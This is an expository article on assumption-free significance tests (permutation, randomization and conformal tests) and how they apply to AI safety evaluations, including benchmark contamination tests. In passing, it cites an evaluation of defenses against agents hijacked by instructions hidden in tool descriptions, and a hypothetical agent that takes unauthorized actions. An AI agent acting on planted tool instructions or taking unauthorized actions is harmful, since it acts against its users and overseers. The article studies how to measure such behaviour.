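# Assumption-free significance tests for claims made in AI safety evaluations

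## What does a significance test guarantee, and which assumptions can it do without?

A significance test is a procedure for deciding whether data fit a hypothesis badly enough to reject it. Scientists use such tests to limit how often they mistake chance for a discovery. Most textbook tests assume a mathematical model of the data, for example that the measurements follow a bell curve or that the sample is large enough for their averages to follow one approximately. A smaller family of tests needs no such model. Permutation tests shuffle the data, randomization tests rely on the experimenter's random assignment, and conformal tests rank a new observation among earlier ones. Statisticians call these methods distribution-free or, more loosely, assumption-free. The oldest date from the 1930s, and researchers now apply these methods to AI safety evaluations.

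In a safety evaluation, a tester records a model's outputs on a limited set of prompts or tasks and draws a conclusion that nearly always covers more than those outputs. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) describes evaluation as an inference from test performance to behavior under conditions the test did not include. According to Kaur, this inference requires a sample large enough to separate a real difference from noise, test inputs that resemble those of actual use, and results that hold beyond the particular prompts tried. A significance test helps only with the first requirement.

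The kind of claim an evaluator makes also matters. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) separates descriptive claims, such as a score on a benchmark, from normative ones, such as "this model is safe enough to release". A significance test can rule out luck as the explanation of a score, at a known error rate. It can't justify a normative claim on its own, because someone still has to decide how much risk is acceptable.

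### Eight cups of tea

The statistician Ronald Fisher explained the logic with an experiment on a lady who said she could taste whether the milk or the tea had gone into her cup first. In *Mathematics of a Lady Tasting Tea* (Fisher, 1956), a reprint from his 1935 book *The Design of Experiments*, she receives eight cups in random order, four with milk poured first and four with tea. She knows there are four of each kind and must pick out the four that had milk first.

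The null hypothesis is the claim that a test tries to reject. Here it says that the order of pouring has no influence on her judgments. There are 70 ways to choose four cups out of eight, and only one of them is right, so under the null hypothesis she sorts the cups perfectly with probability 1/70. She can get three right and one wrong in 16 ways, and so on down:

| Milk-first cups found | Ways | Probability of doing at least this well under the null |
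|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 1/70 (1.4%) |
| 3 | 16 | 17/70 (24.3%) |
| 2 | 36 | 53/70 (75.7%) |
| 1 | 16 | 69/70 (98.6%) |
| 0 | 1 | 70/70 (100%) |

The last column holds the p-values. A p-value is usually defined as the probability, if the null hypothesis is true, of a result at least as extreme as the one observed. The test's guarantee depends on a slightly different property. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (Patra and Jha, 2026), a review of statistical practice, states it as the condition for a valid p-value: when the null hypothesis is true, p is at or below any level *a* with probability at most *a*. If an experimenter rejects the null hypothesis whenever p is 0.05 or less, the probability of rejecting a true one, called the false-positive rate, is therefore at most 5%. With eight cups, only a perfect sorting gives a p-value that low, so the actual rate is 1.4%.

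Power is the probability of rejecting a null hypothesis that is false in some stated way. If the lady has a good but fallible palate and sorts all eight cups correctly on half of her attempts, the test has 50% power. Power depends heavily on the size of the experiment. With six cups, a perfect sorting has probability 1/20 by chance, and Fisher remarks that the experiment would be useless to someone who ignores results that probable. With twelve cups, 37 of the 924 possible choices (4%) contain at most one mistake of each kind, so the lady can make one mistake of each kind and still get a significant result.

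A strict significance threshold can leave a test with no power. Hemerik and Goeman (2019), in *Another look at the Lady Tasting Tea*, simulated experiments on eight subjects, four of whom received a treatment with a large effect. The test detected the effect in 97% of the runs at the 5% level, but in none at the 1% level, because the smallest possible p-value with eight subjects split four and four is 1/70, or about 1.4%.

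### Where the guarantee comes from

The figure 1/70 holds even if the lady doesn't guess at random. Hemerik and Goeman point out that she may have any preference she likes, such as always naming the first four cups. The experimenter chose the true order with equal probability from all 70, so her fixed answer still matches it with probability 1/70. Fisher adds that even if the temperature of each cup, the strength of the tea and the quantity of milk determine in advance exactly which four cups she will name, the chance of a match is still 1/70, provided the experimenter then decides by lot which four get the milk first.

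So the guarantee doesn't depend on a model of the taster, which makes the method attractive for AI. Nobody has a trustworthy probability model of what a large language model will write, but an evaluator who has randomized something about the test doesn't need one.

Randomization neutralizes differences between the cups that exist regardless of which treatment each one gets, but not differences that the experimenter adds along with the treatment. Fisher imagines an experimenter who puts sugar in all the milk-first cups and in none of the others. The lady would then separate the two groups by sweetness and call them either all right or all wrong. Even if she couldn't taste the pouring order at all, she would get a perfect result in 35 cases out of 70 instead of one.

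### What "assumption-free" leaves out and what it keeps

The tea test is exact, meaning that its bound on false positives holds at the actual sample size of eight cups. An asymptotic test reaches its stated false positive rate only as the sample grows, and with eight observations the actual rate may be far from the stated one. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) uses "distribution-free" for methods that place no conditions on the shape of the data's distribution, and "finite-sample" for guarantees that hold at any sample size. "Assumption-free" usually means both distribution-free and finite-sample.

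These tests still assume a symmetry, which in most of them is exchangeability, meaning that every ordering of a set of observations is equally probable. Formally, (Z₁, …, Zₙ) has the same joint distribution as any rearrangement of it. This is weaker than the usual textbook condition that observations are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.). Data that are i.i.d. are always exchangeable, but exchangeable data need not be i.i.d. Angelopoulos and his co-authors give the example of two yes-or-no observations in which the pairs (0,1) and (1,0) each have probability 3/8, while (0,0) and (1,1) each have probability 1/8. The two observations disagree three times out of four, so they are not independent, but swapping them leaves their joint distribution unchanged. Prompts that an evaluator draws at random from a finite pool without replacement are also exchangeable, because every order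 of drawing is equally probable even though each draw changes what is left in the pool.

Exchangeability can still be a strong assumption. Ritzwoller, Romano and Shaikh (2024), in *Randomization Inference*, stress that error control is exact only when the null hypothesis itself implies the symmetry, and that the range of problems where it does is "somewhat limited". If two models' scores follow the same distribution, we can swap scores between the models freely, but we can't if we assume only that their *average* scores are equal, because one model's scores may vary much more than the other's. They also show that a well-chosen test statistic often makes the shuffling test approximately valid for averages in large samples, though its guarantee is then only asymptotic.

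### Symmetry by design and symmetry by assumption

An experimenter can create a symmetry, as Fisher did by randomizing the cups, or an analyst can assume one. Zhang and Zhao (2022), in *What is a randomization test?*, compare two studies of a treatment. In one, the experimenter pairs similar units and tosses a coin to decide which member of each pair gets the treatment. In the other, the analyst takes existing data on treated and untreated units and matches them into similar-looking pairs. Given the same numbers, both analysts can swap the labels within pairs and compute the same p-value. But the second p-value is valid only if nothing besides the treatment distinguishes the members of a pair, and someone may later discover a difference that nobody thought of. Zhang and Zhao call the second kind of test a "quasi-randomization test".

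They show how much this can matter with data from a Melbourne hospital, where six wards lost their weekend allied health services, one ward a month, in an order the researchers had drawn at random. The researchers wanted to know whether patients then stayed longer. Reshuffling the order of the wards gave a p-value of 0.083 for the simple difference in (log-transformed) length of stay. Reshuffling the patients' months of admission or their wards instead gave p-values that round to zero at four decimals. These quasi-randomization tests treat patients in different wards as interchangeable, although the wards had different specialties. When the statistic adjusted for ward, reshuffling the order of the wards also found an effect (p = 0.004). The quasi-randomization tests therefore did not produce a false positive here, but the design could not justify p-values so close to zero.

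The same choice comes up in evaluations of AI agents, which are models that plan and use software tools. Bounite and Iklassov (2026), in *Attributing Security Outcomes in LLM-Agent Evaluations*, test whether a defense makes agents harder to hijack through instructions hidden in a tool's description. An agent's behavior also depends on the order in which its tools appear, which has nothing to do with the defense, so the evaluator sets the order with a new random key for every run. If the defense does nothing, six defended and six undefended runs are twelve draws from the same distribution, and they can be labeled "defended" and "undefended" in 924 ways, as with Fisher's twelve cups. The p-value is the share of those relabelings with a gap in attack success at least as large as the observed one. This is symmetry by design, provided that the runs are otherwise alike.

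Bounite and Iklassov also offer a more sensitive version. Defended and undefended runs share the same six keys, and the test flips the signs of the six differences. Sharing keys removes much of the noise from tool order, but the null hypothesis now includes the condition that each difference varies symmetrically around zero, which the random keys alone do not guarantee. The added sensitivity may well justify relying on this assumption rather than on the design alone.

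When a significance test assumes that the observations would be interchangeable under the null hypothesis, a small p-value may mean either that the null hypothesis is false or that the assumption is wrong. For example, a model might score higher on last year's exam questions than on this year's because it memorized the old questions, or because this year's exam is harder.

### Who bears the burden of proof

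The choice of null hypothesis determines which conclusion stands when the data are weak. Suppose a regulator tolerates harmful answers to fewer than 1% of some class of prompts, and an evaluator tries 100 independently drawn prompts and sees no harmful answers. If the null hypothesis is "the harm rate is below 1%", the data give no reason to reject it and the model passes. If it is "the harm rate is 1% or more", the evaluator can't reject it at the 5% level and the model fails, because a model with a harm rate of exactly 1% would give no harmful answers to 100 prompts 37% of the time. Kaur calculates that lowering this probability below 5% takes 299 prompts, all without a harmful answer.

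A false positive in the first test labels a safe model dangerous, while in the second it labels a dangerous model safe, so a 5% limit on false positives protects the developer in the first test and the public in the second. *Computational Safety for Generative AI* (2025) frames several safety problems as hypothesis tests, and each one assumes the harmless case, such as a legitimate prompt or a legitimate change to a model's weights, until the data show otherwise. This makes sense for a filter that screens ordinary users' requests, because the limit then applies to the share of innocent requests it blocks. It is harder to defend for a decision about whether to release a model that might help someone build a weapon.

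Assumption-free tests limit which claims can serve as the null hypothesis. Fisher argued that "the lady can tell the difference" cannot be one, because it doesn't specify how often she would be right, so nobody can compute a probability from it. "The model is dangerous" is inexact in the same way until someone attaches a number to it, and even "the harm rate is at least 1%" doesn't imply a symmetry that would justify shuffling the data. The hypotheses that do are mostly denials, such as "the defense changes nothing" or "the model never saw this benchmark". In practice, then, these tests tend to put the burden of proof on whoever claims there is a difference. Zhang and Zhao partly get around this by testing the hypothesis that a treatment shifts every outcome by some stated amount. They remove that amount and then reshuffle, but this works only if the shift is the same for every unit.

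### Reading the result

A non-significant result does not show that the null hypothesis is true. Fisher writes that an experiment is "capable of disproving, but never of proving" it. A lady who finds three of the four cups gets a p-value of 0.24, but she may still have a real, imperfect talent that eight cups are too few to reveal. The problem is worse for rare harms. On a benchmark of 520 prompts, a model that responds harmfully once in a thousand times has a 59% chance of giving no harmful responses. A model with half that harm rate has a 77% chance, so seeing no harmful responses barely helps to tell the two models apart.

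Claiming that an effect is negligible requires a different test. Patra and Jha recommend deciding beforehand how large an effect must be to matter, then running an equivalence test, whose null hypothesis is that the effect is at least that large. This shifts the burden of proof to the person claiming the effect is negligible.

A p-value is calculated on the assumption that the null hypothesis is true, so it cannot be the probability that the hypothesis is true. Patra and Jha give the example of a trial of a reading app that yields p = 0.034, and they warn that this does not mean a 97% chance that the app works. Suppose an auditor screens 1,000 models for a hidden defect that 20 of them have, using a test with a 5% false-positive rate and 80% power. The auditor will flag about 16 of the defective models and 49 of the sound ones, so about three quarters of the flagged models are sound, even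 though the test's false-positive rate is exactly 5%. If 500 of the 1,000 had the defect, only about 6% of the flagged models would be sound. The test is the same in both cases, so to judge how likely a flagged model is to be defective, the auditor has to learn from another source how common the defect is.

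## How do shuffling, random assignment and ranking produce an exact p-value?

Permutation, randomization and conformal tests all get their p-values from one fact about ranks. If n + 1 scores are exchangeable and no two are equal, then any one of them, say the last, is equally likely to have each rank from 1 (largest) to n + 1 (smallest). This is because exchangeability makes all (n + 1)! orderings of the scores equally likely, and the last score has rank k in n! of them. Its probability of having rank k is therefore n!/(n + 1)! = 1/(n + 1) for every k.

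*An Information Theoretic Perspective on Conformal Prediction* (2024) defines a p-value from this count as the rank divided by the number of scores. For example, with 19 earlier scores and one new score, the new score is the largest with probability 1/20 and among the two largest with probability 2/20. An evaluator who ranks the new score from the top and divides its rank by 20 gets a p-value of 5% or less exactly 5% of the time. The count works for any distribution and any n.

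Ties make the p-value conservative, so false positives are rarer than the stated rate. Let p be the share of the n + 1 scores that are at least as large as the last one, counting the last one itself. Then p is at most k/(n + 1) exactly when at most k scores are at or above the last one. At most k scores in any list can meet that condition, and the last score is equally likely to be any member of the list, so the probability that p is at most k/(n + 1) is itself at most k/(n + 1). If two of 20 scores share the top value, each has p = 2/20, and no score has p = 1/20. Breaking ties at random restores the exact rate, but the test result can then depend on how a tie is broken.

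### Shuffling the data

In a permutation test, the scores to be ranked are values of a statistic, one from the real data and the rest from shuffled copies. Say that graders mark 30 of a model's answers in English and 30 in Swahili, and the null hypothesis is that the marks in both languages come from the same distribution. The evaluator computes a statistic, such as the English average minus the Swahili average. She then deals the 60 marks at random into two groups of 30 and computes it again, m times in all. Under the null hypothesis the real grouping is just one more random deal, so the m + 1 values are exchangeable. If b of the shuffles give a value at least as large as the real one, then

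p = (1 + b)/(m + 1).

The added 1 counts the real grouping. Phipson and Smyth (2010), in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, show that leaving it out usually raises the false-positive rate, even though b/m is an unbiased estimate of the p-value that all possible shuffles would give. By the rank argument, b is equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to m when the null hypothesis is true, so b/m is zero with probability 1/(m + 1). With 20 shuffles and a 5% threshold, the evaluator rejects when b is 0 or 1, which happens 2 times in 21, or 9.5% of the time. A simulation in permaverse's software guide, *On the exactness of permutation tests*, gave a similar result. Across 10,000 pairs of samples from identical distributions, the test rejected the null hypothesis for 8.8% of pairs without the added 1 and 4.3% with it.

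With many shuffles the error is tiny for a single test, but it can invalidate the results of a large batch of tests. Phipson and Smyth describe a study of 30,000 genes with 1,000 shuffles per gene. Even if no gene differs between the groups, about 30 will have an estimated p-value of zero. These genes will remain significant after any correction for multiple testing, because zero is below every threshold.

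With the correct formula, m shuffles cannot give a p-value below 1/(m + 1). An evaluator who runs 100 tests and divides a 5% error rate equally among them needs a p-value of 0.0005 or less to call any one result significant, which takes at least 1,999 shuffles. Extra shuffles help only if some arrangements remain untried, and Fisher's eight cups allow only 70. When shuffling takes too much computation, the evaluator can shuffle bins of observations instead of single ones. Domingo-Enrich, Dwivedi and Mackey (2025), in *Cheap Permutation Testing*, prove that for a broad class of statistics this keeps the test exact and loses little power.

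The guarantee holds for any statistic, even a badly biased one. Ritzwoller and colleagues describe a long dispute over whether basketball players have "hot hands". In a 1985 study, Cornell players took 100 shots each, and the researchers compared each player's success rate after a run of hits with the rate after a run of misses. A standard t-test found no significant difference. Decades later, two economists noticed that in a purely random sequence of this length the difference is negative on average, which can hide real streaks. Shuffling the order of a player's own shots accounts for this bias, because the shuffled sequences have it too. For one shooter, the shuffles gave p = 0.0008. Without that shooter, the data don't provide enough evidence to reject randomness.

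The evaluator has less freedom in choosing the shuffles. They can draw shuffles at random from all possible orders, or use every shuffle in a group, which is a set where undoing a shuffle or combining two always gives another member of the set. According to *Permutation tests using arbitrary permutation distributions* (2022), the usual calculation is not valid in general for a fixed set that is not a group. For example, suppose an evaluator compares the real order of three distinct observations with only two alternatives, one swapping the first and second observations and the other swapping the first and third. Let the statistic be 1 for the orders low-middle-high, middle-high-low and high-low-middle, and 0 for the other three. Any swap turns a 1 into a 0. So half the time the real order has a higher statistic than both alternatives and p is 1/3, although a valid p-value would be that low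 at most a third of the time.

The evaluator must also fix the number of shuffles, m, in advance rather than adding shuffles until p looks small. Choosing when to stop based on the results requires other tools, such as e-values, which measure evidence in a way that permits repeated looks.

### Two models on the same questions

When two models answer the same questions, some questions are hard for both, and shuffling all the scores together adds that variation to the noise. It is better to randomly swap the two models' scores within each question, where a swap flips the sign of the difference. *Exact Paired-Permutation Testing for Structured Test Statistics* (Zmigrod, Vieira and Cotterell, 2022) describes this as a common test in language processing. Its null hypothesis is that the scores don't depend on which system produced them. With N questions there are 2^N patterns of swaps, all equally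 probable if the questions are independent (several questions about the same passage would not be).

Suppose two models differ on 10 questions, and model A is right on 9 of them. Questions that both models get right, or both get wrong, have a difference of zero, so flipping the sign does nothing. The signs of the other ten differences can be arranged in 2^10 = 1,024 ways. Model A wins all ten questions in 1 of these arrangements and exactly nine questions in 10 of them, so the one-sided p-value is 11/1,024, or about 1.1%. The two-sided p-value, which also counts equally lopsided wins for model B, is 22/1,024, or 2.1%. Both p-values are the same whether the benchmark has 20 questions or 20,000, but on the larger one model A's lead is only 0.04 percentage points.

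This calculation is the exact form of McNemar's test, which Quinn McNemar published in 1947 for comparing proportions in matched samples. The textbook version squares the difference between the two win counts, divides by their sum and compares the result with a chi-squared distribution. Here that gives (9 − 1)²/10 = 6.4 and a two-sided p-value of 1.1%, about half the exact value. With so few disagreements, counting the patterns is safer than using the chi-squared approximation.

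For right-or-wrong answers to independently drawn questions, the sign-flip test can be used to test the hypothesis most evaluators have in mind, that the two models are equally accurate. If they are, "A right, B wrong" is exactly as probable as "A wrong, B right", so flipping signs leaves the distribution of differences unchanged. With graded scores, the differences can average zero without being symmetric around it. For example, model A might be slightly better on most questions and much worse on a few. Ritzwoller and colleagues show that the sign-flip test of an average is still approximately valid in that case, provided the sample is large and the differences have finite variance.

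A large benchmark has too many patterns (2^N) to list, so most people sample them. For whole-number scores, Zmigrod et al. compute the exact p-value without listing the patterns. Their algorithm combines the questions' separate two-way choices into the distribution of the total. On 10,000 sentences, it ran ten times faster than drawing 20,000 random patterns. The random version they compare it with leaves out the added 1, which hardly matters at 20,000 draws but would matter at 20.

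### Random assignment and the sharp null hypothesis

In a randomization test, as with Fisher's cups, the symmetry comes from the experiment itself. The arithmetic is often the same as in a permutation test, and Zhang and Zhao note that few people distinguish the two terms in practice.

Suppose an evaluator has 20 tasks for an AI agent. She randomly selects 10 and adds a warning against unauthorized actions to their instructions. The agent misbehaves on 2 of the 10 tasks with the warning and 8 of the 10 without it. The sharp null hypothesis says that the treatment changes no unit's outcome. Here, that means the agent would have behaved the same way on each task with or without the warning. *A paradox from randomization-based causal inference* (2014) explains that the hypothesis is "sharp" because it specifies every unobserved outcome. If it is true, the agent would have misbehaved on the same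 10 tasks whichever 10 had received the warning, and only the selection of tasks was random.

There are 184,756 ways to choose 10 tasks out of 20. In 2,126 of them, at most two of the ten tasks that went wrong get the warning, so p = 2,126/184,756, or about 1.2%. This is Fisher's exact test, which textbooks usually present as a test for a two-by-two table whose row and column totals are fixed. Random assignment gives a reason to treat them as fixed, because the evaluator decided how many tasks would get the warning and, under the sharp null hypothesis, the number of tasks that go wrong doesn't depend on which tasks get it.

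If there are too many assignments to list, the evaluator can draw m more at random by the procedure that produced the real one, and compute the statistic for each without rerunning the experiment. Under the sharp null hypothesis, the real assignment is one of m + 1 draws from the same procedure, so the rank argument applies and p is again (1 + b)/(m + 1).

The imaginary draws have to follow the same rules as the real one. *Randomization-based Inference for Bernoulli-Trial Experiments and Implications for Observational Studies* (2017) uses the same three-step procedure for every design it discusses and changes only the assignment probabilities. If the evaluator had tossed a coin for each task, the number of warnings would vary from draw to draw. If she had matched the tasks in ten pairs and tossed a coin within each pair, she could swap labels only within pairs, which would leave 1,024 possible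 assignments. The possible assignments need not form a mathematical group. In the example with three observations, a p-value of 1/3 would be valid if an experimenter had actually chosen among those three arrangements by lot.

An agent may behave differently each time it attempts a task, so its outcomes are not fixed. Ritzwoller and colleagues prove that the test is still exact when the units are independent draws from a population and the treatment does not change the *distribution* of outcomes for units with the same recorded characteristics.

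Rejecting the sharp null hypothesis is evidence that the warning changed the agent's behavior on at least some tasks. It doesn't show that the warning reduces misbehavior on average, since the warning might prevent some violations and provoke others. Statisticians call a claim about one aspect of the distribution, such as its average, a weak null hypothesis. *Randomized Empirical Processes by Algebraic Groups, and Tests for Weak Null Hypotheses* (2019) notes that a randomization test of such a claim is generally not exact.

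### Ranking a new observation

A conformal test asks whether one new observation fits in with a set of reference observations, the calibration set. The analyst chooses a score that measures how unusual an observation is, such as the size of a model's prediction error, and computes

p = (1 + number of calibration scores at least as large as the new one)/(n + 1),

where n is the size of the calibration set. If the new observation is exchangeable with the calibration set, this is a valid p-value by the rank argument. It is also a permutation test in disguise. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* shows that going through all (n + 1)! shuffles, with the score of the last observation as the statistic, gives the same number. *Class conditional conformal prediction for multiple inputs by p-value aggregation* (2025) describes it as a Wilcoxon-Mann-Whitney test, the classic comparison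 of two samples by ranks, in which one sample has only a single member. Kuchibhotla (2020), in *Exchangeability, Conformal Prediction, and Rank Tests*, likewise traces both methods to exchangeability.

The analyst may use any score that treats the new observation and the calibration set alike. Errors on a model's own training data fail this condition. The model has already adapted to those examples, so a perfectly ordinary new one will tend to look strange beside them. The split procedure avoids the problem in three steps:

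1. Train the model and settle on a score, using one part of the data.
2. Compute the scores of a separate calibration set.
3. Rank the new observation's score among them.

Full conformal prediction trains the model on all the data, including the new observation, which also treats every observation alike. But if the new observation's label is unknown, the analyst may have to retrain the model once for every possible label, so most people use the split version.

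The same test can produce predictions. Suppose a classifier sorts messages by topic, and the score of a topic is 1 minus the probability that the classifier gives it. The calibration set has 19 messages whose true topics are known. For a new message, the analyst tries out each topic in turn and asks how unusual the message would be if that topic were correct:

| Candidate topic | Classifier's probability | Score | Calibration scores at least as large | p-value |
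|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 0.70 | 0.30 | 8 | 9/20 = 0.45 |
| Medicine | 0.25 | 0.75 | 2 | 3/20 = 0.15 |
| Cooking | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0 | 1/20 = 0.05 |

At the 10% level the analyst rejects cooking and keeps the other two, so the prediction set is {chemistry, medicine}. Statisticians call this inverting a test. The set leaves out the true topic only if that topic's p-value is 10% or less, which happens at most 10% of the time. This guarantee holds even with a poor classifier, but the sets are larger and less informative. With fewer than nine calibration messages, no p-value could be as low as 10%, and the set would always contain every topic.

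The 10% is an average over all new messages and all calibration sets the analyst might have drawn. It need not hold for messages she picks afterwards. Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues (2025), in *Classification with Reject Option*, study a system with two possible labels that acts only when the prediction set contains exactly one of them. A set with both labels can never be wrong. If half the sets contain both labels, the other half contain one, and the overall error rate is 5%, then all the errors fall among the single-label sets, and the system is wrong in 10% of the cases where it acts. They point out that several earlier papers used incorrect formulas for this rate.

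Some topics may also be harder than others, so that errors are concentrated in one of them. *Class conditional conformal prediction for multiple inputs by p-value aggregation* describes how to fix this by ranking each candidate label only against calibration examples with that label. The guarantee then holds for each label separately, but each label needs enough calibration examples.

### Equal distributions and equal averages

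A permutation test of equal distributions can give very inaccurate p-values when an evaluator uses it to test for equal averages. Suppose she has 50 scores from one model and 450 from another. The true averages are equal, but the variance is 4 for the first model's scores and 1 for the second's. She shuffles the scores and uses the raw difference in averages as her statistic.

The real difference has a variance of 4/50 + 1/450, or about 0.082. Shuffling mixes the two samples, so each shuffled group has roughly the pooled variance, 0.1 × 4 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.3. The shuffled difference then has a variance of only 1.3 × (1/50 + 1/450), or about 0.029. The evaluator is comparing a widely varying statistic with a reference distribution that is much too narrow, and rejects far too often. The large-sample formulas in Chung and Romano (2013), in *Exact and asymptotically robust permutation tests*, imply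 these error rates for a two-sided test at a nominal 5%:

| Sample sizes | Variances | Standard deviation of the real difference | Standard deviation after shuffling | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 and 450 | 4 and 1 | 0.287 | 0.170 | 25% |
| 50 and 450 | 1 and 4 | 0.170 | 0.287 | 0.1% |
| 250 and 250 | 4 and 1 | 0.141 | 0.141 | 5% |

If the smaller sample has the smaller variance, the test's false-positive rate falls far below the nominal level, and the test loses power. Chung and Romano show that for averages, the two rates match in large samples only when the sample sizes or the variances are equal. For medians, even equal sample sizes don't guarantee a match in general.

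This is consistent with the test being exact, because the two distributions do differ. The mistake is to read the rejection as a difference in averages, which can lead the evaluator to name the wrong winner. The first model seems better in half of the 25%, so if its true average were very slightly lower, she would still declare it the winner about 12% of the time.

Chung and Romano fix this by studentizing the statistic, which means dividing the difference in averages by an estimate of its standard deviation. In the example, the divisor is √(s₁²/50 + s₂²/450), where s₁² and s₂² are the variances within the two groups. The evaluator recomputes the divisor after every shuffle, dividing the real difference by about 0.287 and the shuffled ones by about 0.170, so in large samples both follow the same standard normal curve. The test remains exact if the distributions are identical, and it is approximately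 valid if only the averages are equal.

Ritzwoller and colleagues tried the raw and studentized versions on survey data about the earnings of 50,742 workers. They shifted the log earnings so that men and women had the same average, then repeatedly drew samples of 100 people with varying shares of men. The test using the raw difference rejected the true hypothesis of equal averages too often, especially after they shrank the variance of the women's earnings further. The studentized test's rejection rate stayed close to the nominal rate. Studentizing takes almost no extra computation, so there is little reason to use the raw difference when the variances might differ.

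Single right-or-wrong scores don't have this problem if they are independent. Each score has only two possible values, so its average determines its whole distribution, and two models with the same accuracy have the same distribution of scores. The distributions can differ when each question's score is an average over several attempts. Suppose two models attempt every question ten times, and both succeed half the time overall. One always solves half of the questions and never solves the rest, so its scores are all 0 or 1 and have a variance of 0.25. The other has a 50% chance of success on every attempt, and its scores have a variance of 0.025. With averaged scores like these, an evaluator who has unequal numbers of questions for the two models should studentize.

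### Averages that have no limit

The studentized test is only approximately valid for averages, and no other statistic can fully fix this. In 1956 the statisticians Raj Bahadur and Leonard Savage considered tests of an average when the observations have no upper or lower limit and we assume only that their distribution has an average. They proved that any test that keeps its false-positive rate at or below 5% for all such distributions also has at most 5% power, which is too little to be useful.

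If damage has no upper limit, a test of average damage can't rule out a disaster too rare to appear in the trial. Suppose an evaluator will clear an agent if a test rejects the hypothesis that it causes at least $100 of damage per task on average. Agent A causes $10 on average. Agent B behaves like agent A, except that once in a million tasks it causes an additional $100 million of damage, which raises its average to $110. In a trial of 1,000 tasks, agent B has a 99.9% chance of causing no disaster, and its record then looks like one of agent A's. A test that is valid at the 5% level can clear agent B at most 5% of the time, so it can clear agent A at most 0.05/0.999 of the time, or barely over 5%. By making the imagined disaster rarer and more expensive, we can bring that limit as close to 5% as we like.

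The argument fails when the scores have known limits, because a rare event can then shift the average only slightly. For 1,000 independent scores between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality guarantees that the observed average exceeds the true average by more than 0.039 at most 5% of the time, whatever the distribution. Benchmark accuracy has such limits, but damage in dollars has them only if the evaluator caps it. The test is then about average capped damage and does not measure how far a disaster goes beyond the cap.

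## Can a test prove that a model was trained on a benchmark?

Benchmark accuracy always lies between 0% and 100%, so an evaluator can test it without worrying about rare disasters. But a high score is weak evidence of ability if the benchmark's questions were in the model's training data, which is called contamination. This often happens by accident, because developers collect training text from the web, where benchmarks are posted. In *DyePack*, Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-2-7B-Chat for a single pass on part of MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of exam questions with ten options each. The model's accuracy on those questions rose from 16.1% to 47.5%.

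Contamination can distort safety claims in two ways. An inflated capability score may lead a developer to put strict safeguards around a model that doesn't need them. A contaminated safety benchmark is more worrying, because a model trained on the benchmark's harmful requests, paired with suitable refusals, may refuse those requests but comply with similar ones. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* says that capability measurements inform the company's decisions about safety and deployment, and that flawed evaluations can misrepresent safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough).

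Developers rarely disclose their training data, so an outside evaluator has to look for traces of the benchmark in the model's behavior.

### Comparing the published order with shuffled orders

*Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (Oren, Meister and colleagues, 2023) turned this search into a permutation test. A language model assigns a probability to any text, and evaluators usually work with its logarithm, the log-probability. If the items in a benchmark file are exchangeable and the model never saw the file, their published order is one of many equally probable orders. A model that trained on the file may have memorized the order of the items, in which case it will assign the published order an unusually high probability.

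The evaluator joins the items into one long text in the published order and records the model's log-probability for it. She then shuffles the items and records the log-probability again, m times in all. If b shuffles score at least as high as the published order, the p-value is the usual (1 + b)/(m + 1). (The sentence that defines p in the paper speaks of shuffles with *lower* likelihood, but the formula below it correctly counts those with higher likelihood.)

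The proof assumes that the items are exchangeable, so the dataset X has the same distribution as a shuffled copy of X. Under the null hypothesis the model is independent of X, so the pair (model, X) also has the same distribution as the pair (model, shuffled X). Anything computed from the pair, including the log-probability, therefore has the same distribution for both, and the rank argument applies. This holds whatever the model's biases. For example, a model may assign higher probability to orders that put similar questions side by side, but it will do so for the shuffled copies too.

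Very small p-values require many shuffles, and the model must process the whole benchmark for each one. Oren and colleagues therefore propose a sharded test. They cut the benchmark into shards of consecutive items and shuffle only within each shard. For each shard, they subtract the average log-probability of the shuffled orders from the log-probability of the published order. They then use a t-test to check whether the mean difference is positive. This can produce very small p-values with few shuffles, because the published order only has to score above average in most shards.

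The t-test is valid only asymptotically, as the number of shards grows, and the proof assumes i.i.d. items and a finite variance. This is good enough for a 5% threshold, but it gives little assurance that a p-value like 10⁻¹¹ is accurate. The true probability could be 10⁻⁸, a thousand times larger, and the absolute difference would still be tiny.

An evaluator can get very small, exact p-values by counting. Suppose a benchmark's creators put its items in random order. The evaluator cuts the file into 50 shards, shuffles each shard once, and counts the shards in which the model gives the published order a higher log-probability than the shuffled order. If the model never saw the file, this happens with probability 1/2 in each shard, independently of the others (leaving ties aside). The probability that it happens in 45 or more shards is then about 2 in a billion. Counting ignores the size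 of the differences, so this version of the test has less power when the sizes are informative.

Oren and colleagues measured the power of their tests by training a 1.4-billion-parameter model from scratch on Wikipedia text mixed with ten test sets. Most of the sets had about 1,000 items or fewer. Some sets appeared once in the training data and others up to 100 times.

| Test set | Copies in training data | Permutation test (100 shuffles) | Sharded test |
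|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 1 | 0.099 | 0.156 |
| HellaSwag | 1 | 0.485 | 0.478 |
| OpenbookQA | 1 | 0.544 | 0.462 |
| MNLI | 10 | 0.009 | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| TruthfulQA | 10 | 0.009 | 3 × 10⁻¹³ |
| Natural Questions | 10 | 0.009 | too small to compute |

Neither test detected a set that appeared only once. With ten or more copies, every permutation p-value was 1/101, the lowest possible value. In a second experiment with one to seven copies, the sharded test detected some sets at two copies and became fairly reliable at around four.

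### An audit of public models

Oren and colleagues then applied the sharded test to four public models (LLaMA2-7B, Mistral-7B, Pythia-1.4B and GPT-2 XL) and found little evidence of contamination. The lowest p-value was 0.001, for Mistral on the science questions of ARC-Easy, but it was one of 38 in their results table. If none of the models had seen any of the benchmarks and the tests were independent, at least one p-value would be 0.001 or lower about 4% of the time. Oren and colleagues consider the result right at the boundary of significance after correcting for the number of tests.

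A bigger problem is that nobody knows whether these benchmarks are exchangeable. A file may contain running numbers, or its creators may have put near-duplicates next to each other. A model could then assign the published order a higher probability than a shuffled one, even if it never saw the file in training. As a check, Oren and colleagues ran the test on BioMedLM, which was trained only on biomedical papers from PubMed. The p-values on seven benchmarks ranged from 0.24 to 0.98, so any regularities in those files did not affect BioMedLM's results, though they might affect a more capable model's.

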